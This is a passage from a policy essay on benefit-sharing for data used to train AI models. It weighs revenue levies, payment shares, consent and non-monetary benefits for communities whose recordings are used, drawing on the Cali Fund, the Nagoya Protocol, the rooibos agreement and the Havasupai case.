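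Contributors can also cheat by registering copies of their data. If the first archive registers a copy of itself under another name, there are three contributors, so the second archive comes first in only a third of the orders. The second archive's payment falls to about $36,700, while the first archive and its copy together collect about $63,300.

The payment for the community's recordings depends largely on how their value is measured, and no calculation can settle which measure to use. The recordings add almost nothing to a general-purpose model's average performance across all languages, but they may account for nearly all of its ability in the community's language. If the developer chooses the measure, it has an obvious interest in using the average. Any valuation at the time of training would also miss uses that appear later.

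### An invented levy

Suppose a country charges AI companies 0.1% of their revenue there, the Cali Fund's rate, and that revenue totals $10 billion a year. The levy would raise $10 million a year. If 100 million people contributed data, each would receive 10 cents, which is less than it would usually cost to find them and send the money.

Pooling the same $10 million, instead of dividing it into tiny shares, makes it useful. It would pay for 400 community projects at $25,000 each. A grant of that size might pay someone part-time to transcribe recordings, or buy a village archive the equipment to store its own, though it would not pay for building a speech model.

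If the levy instead paid by the hour for a dataset as large as Whisper's 680,000 hours, the community's 500 hours would earn about $7,400, and most of the money would go to speakers of widely recorded languages. Equal grants would favour small languages, but they would also pay communities whose data no developer had used. The levy would then be closer to a tax that supports languages than to payment for a contribution. That may be good policy, but it would not give the community any say over the stories.

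Someone would also have to choose the 400 projects. If a ministry chose them, a people in dispute with its government might receive nothing. The Yerevan draft deals with this partly by allowing direct payments to institutions that communities themselves have identified.

### Whether payment repairs missing consent or buys it

When a community agrees to let a model train on its recordings, it cannot know whether the model will earn $1 million or $10 billion. If it accepts a fixed price, it might sell the recordings for far too little. A share of revenue removes the need to predict their value, because the payment rises with the model's income.

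But the community may also care where the income comes from. If an insurer uses a synthetic storyteller to sell policies, the community receives a share of the revenue from an advertisement it would have refused. A more successful advertisement brings a larger payment but also causes greater offence. Benefit-sharing therefore doesn't replace asking people whether they accept a use, even though it can make up for not knowing how valuable that use will be.

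Supporters can reply that asking is sometimes impossible. The Nagoya Protocol required governments to consider a global benefit-sharing mechanism for cases in which it is "not possible to grant or obtain prior informed consent". This is true of much of the material in today's models, because the contributors have died or nobody recorded who they were. Similarly, companies had sold rooibos tea for about a century before South Africa's rooibos industry agreed in 2019 to pay Khoi and San councils 1.5% of the farm-gate price, in recognition of their peoples' traditional knowledge of the plant. It was too late to ask permission, but without the agreement the Khoi and San would have continued to receive nothing.

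Opponents fear that payment will become the normal way to avoid asking for consent. Lawyers distinguish between a right that others can override only with the owner's agreement and a right that they can override by paying. A compulsory levy changes the first kind into the second, as India's proposal does openly. A developer that could train on everything by paying 0.1% of its revenue would have little reason to spend a year seeking a village council's consent.

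Campaigners have raised the same worry about gene sequences. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, says the mechanism must not become another way to extract and commercialise genetic resources without "accountability, prior informed consent or fair and equitable benefit-sharing". The alliance wants Indigenous Peoples to have a say in how others generate and use sequences, as well as a share of the money.

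Contributors to the Cali Fund are supposed to receive a certificate. Under the Yerevan draft, certificates may provide "legal certainty", but the arrangement does not affect national rules on access, so a government could still require consent. Companies would like the certificate to be sufficient in every country, which is understandable if they would otherwise have to pay twice. An AI levy would face the same pressure. Its certificate should record only that the developer has paid. If it also mentioned permission, the developer could use it as evidence of consent whenever a community complained.

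Payment works best as a repair when people would have agreed for a fair price. This may be true of a linguist's recordings of greetings and numbers, or of a company's product manuals. If people would have refused at any price, no payment can put them in the position they would have chosen. But a developer usually can't tell whether people would have agreed unless it asks them, and the levy appeals to developers partly because it would let them avoid asking.

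The restricted winter stories belong in the second group. An offer of money for them can be an insult, because it treats the duty to guard them as something for sale. If a council accepted the money, the developer might later describe it as a licence fee. The developer should leave restricted stories out of training, whatever levy it pays. If it has already trained on them, it may owe compensation for the harm, but paying it should not entitle the developer to use the stories in its next model. The Havasupai settlement kept compensation separate from permission to some extent, since it provided for the return of the blood as well as a payment.

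Outsiders who avoid payment because they find it distasteful can also harm a poor community by denying it income. Large payments may pressure people to agree, but taking valuable recordings for nothing is hardly more respectful. The community should decide for each story whether it is sacred, private or for sale.

Benefits other than money avoid some of these problems. A transcription tool for the community's language serves everyone who speaks it, including people who never recorded anything, and nobody has to calculate shares. The developer could also return corrected transcripts, train local engineers or pay for computers. These benefits may be worth much more to the community than $7,400.

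Non-monetary benefits can also be a cheap substitute for payment. Free accounts on the developer's own service cost it little and make the community dependent on a company that can close the service or raise the price. A small transcription model that the community runs itself is a better benefit because the community can keep using it after its relationship with the developer ends. Even a useful benefit does not excuse a developer from explaining what people are consenting to. The free summer courses that some Havasupai received did not authorise the research on schizophrenia.

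The timing of benefits affects whether later consent is free. If the developer stops paying, or switches off the language tool, whenever the community's board refuses a new use, the board will find it hard to refuse anything. The agreement should therefore treat payment for past training as a debt the developer owes whatever the board decides next. The developer could offer more for a voice service or a release of the weights, but if the board refuses, the community should lose only that extra money.
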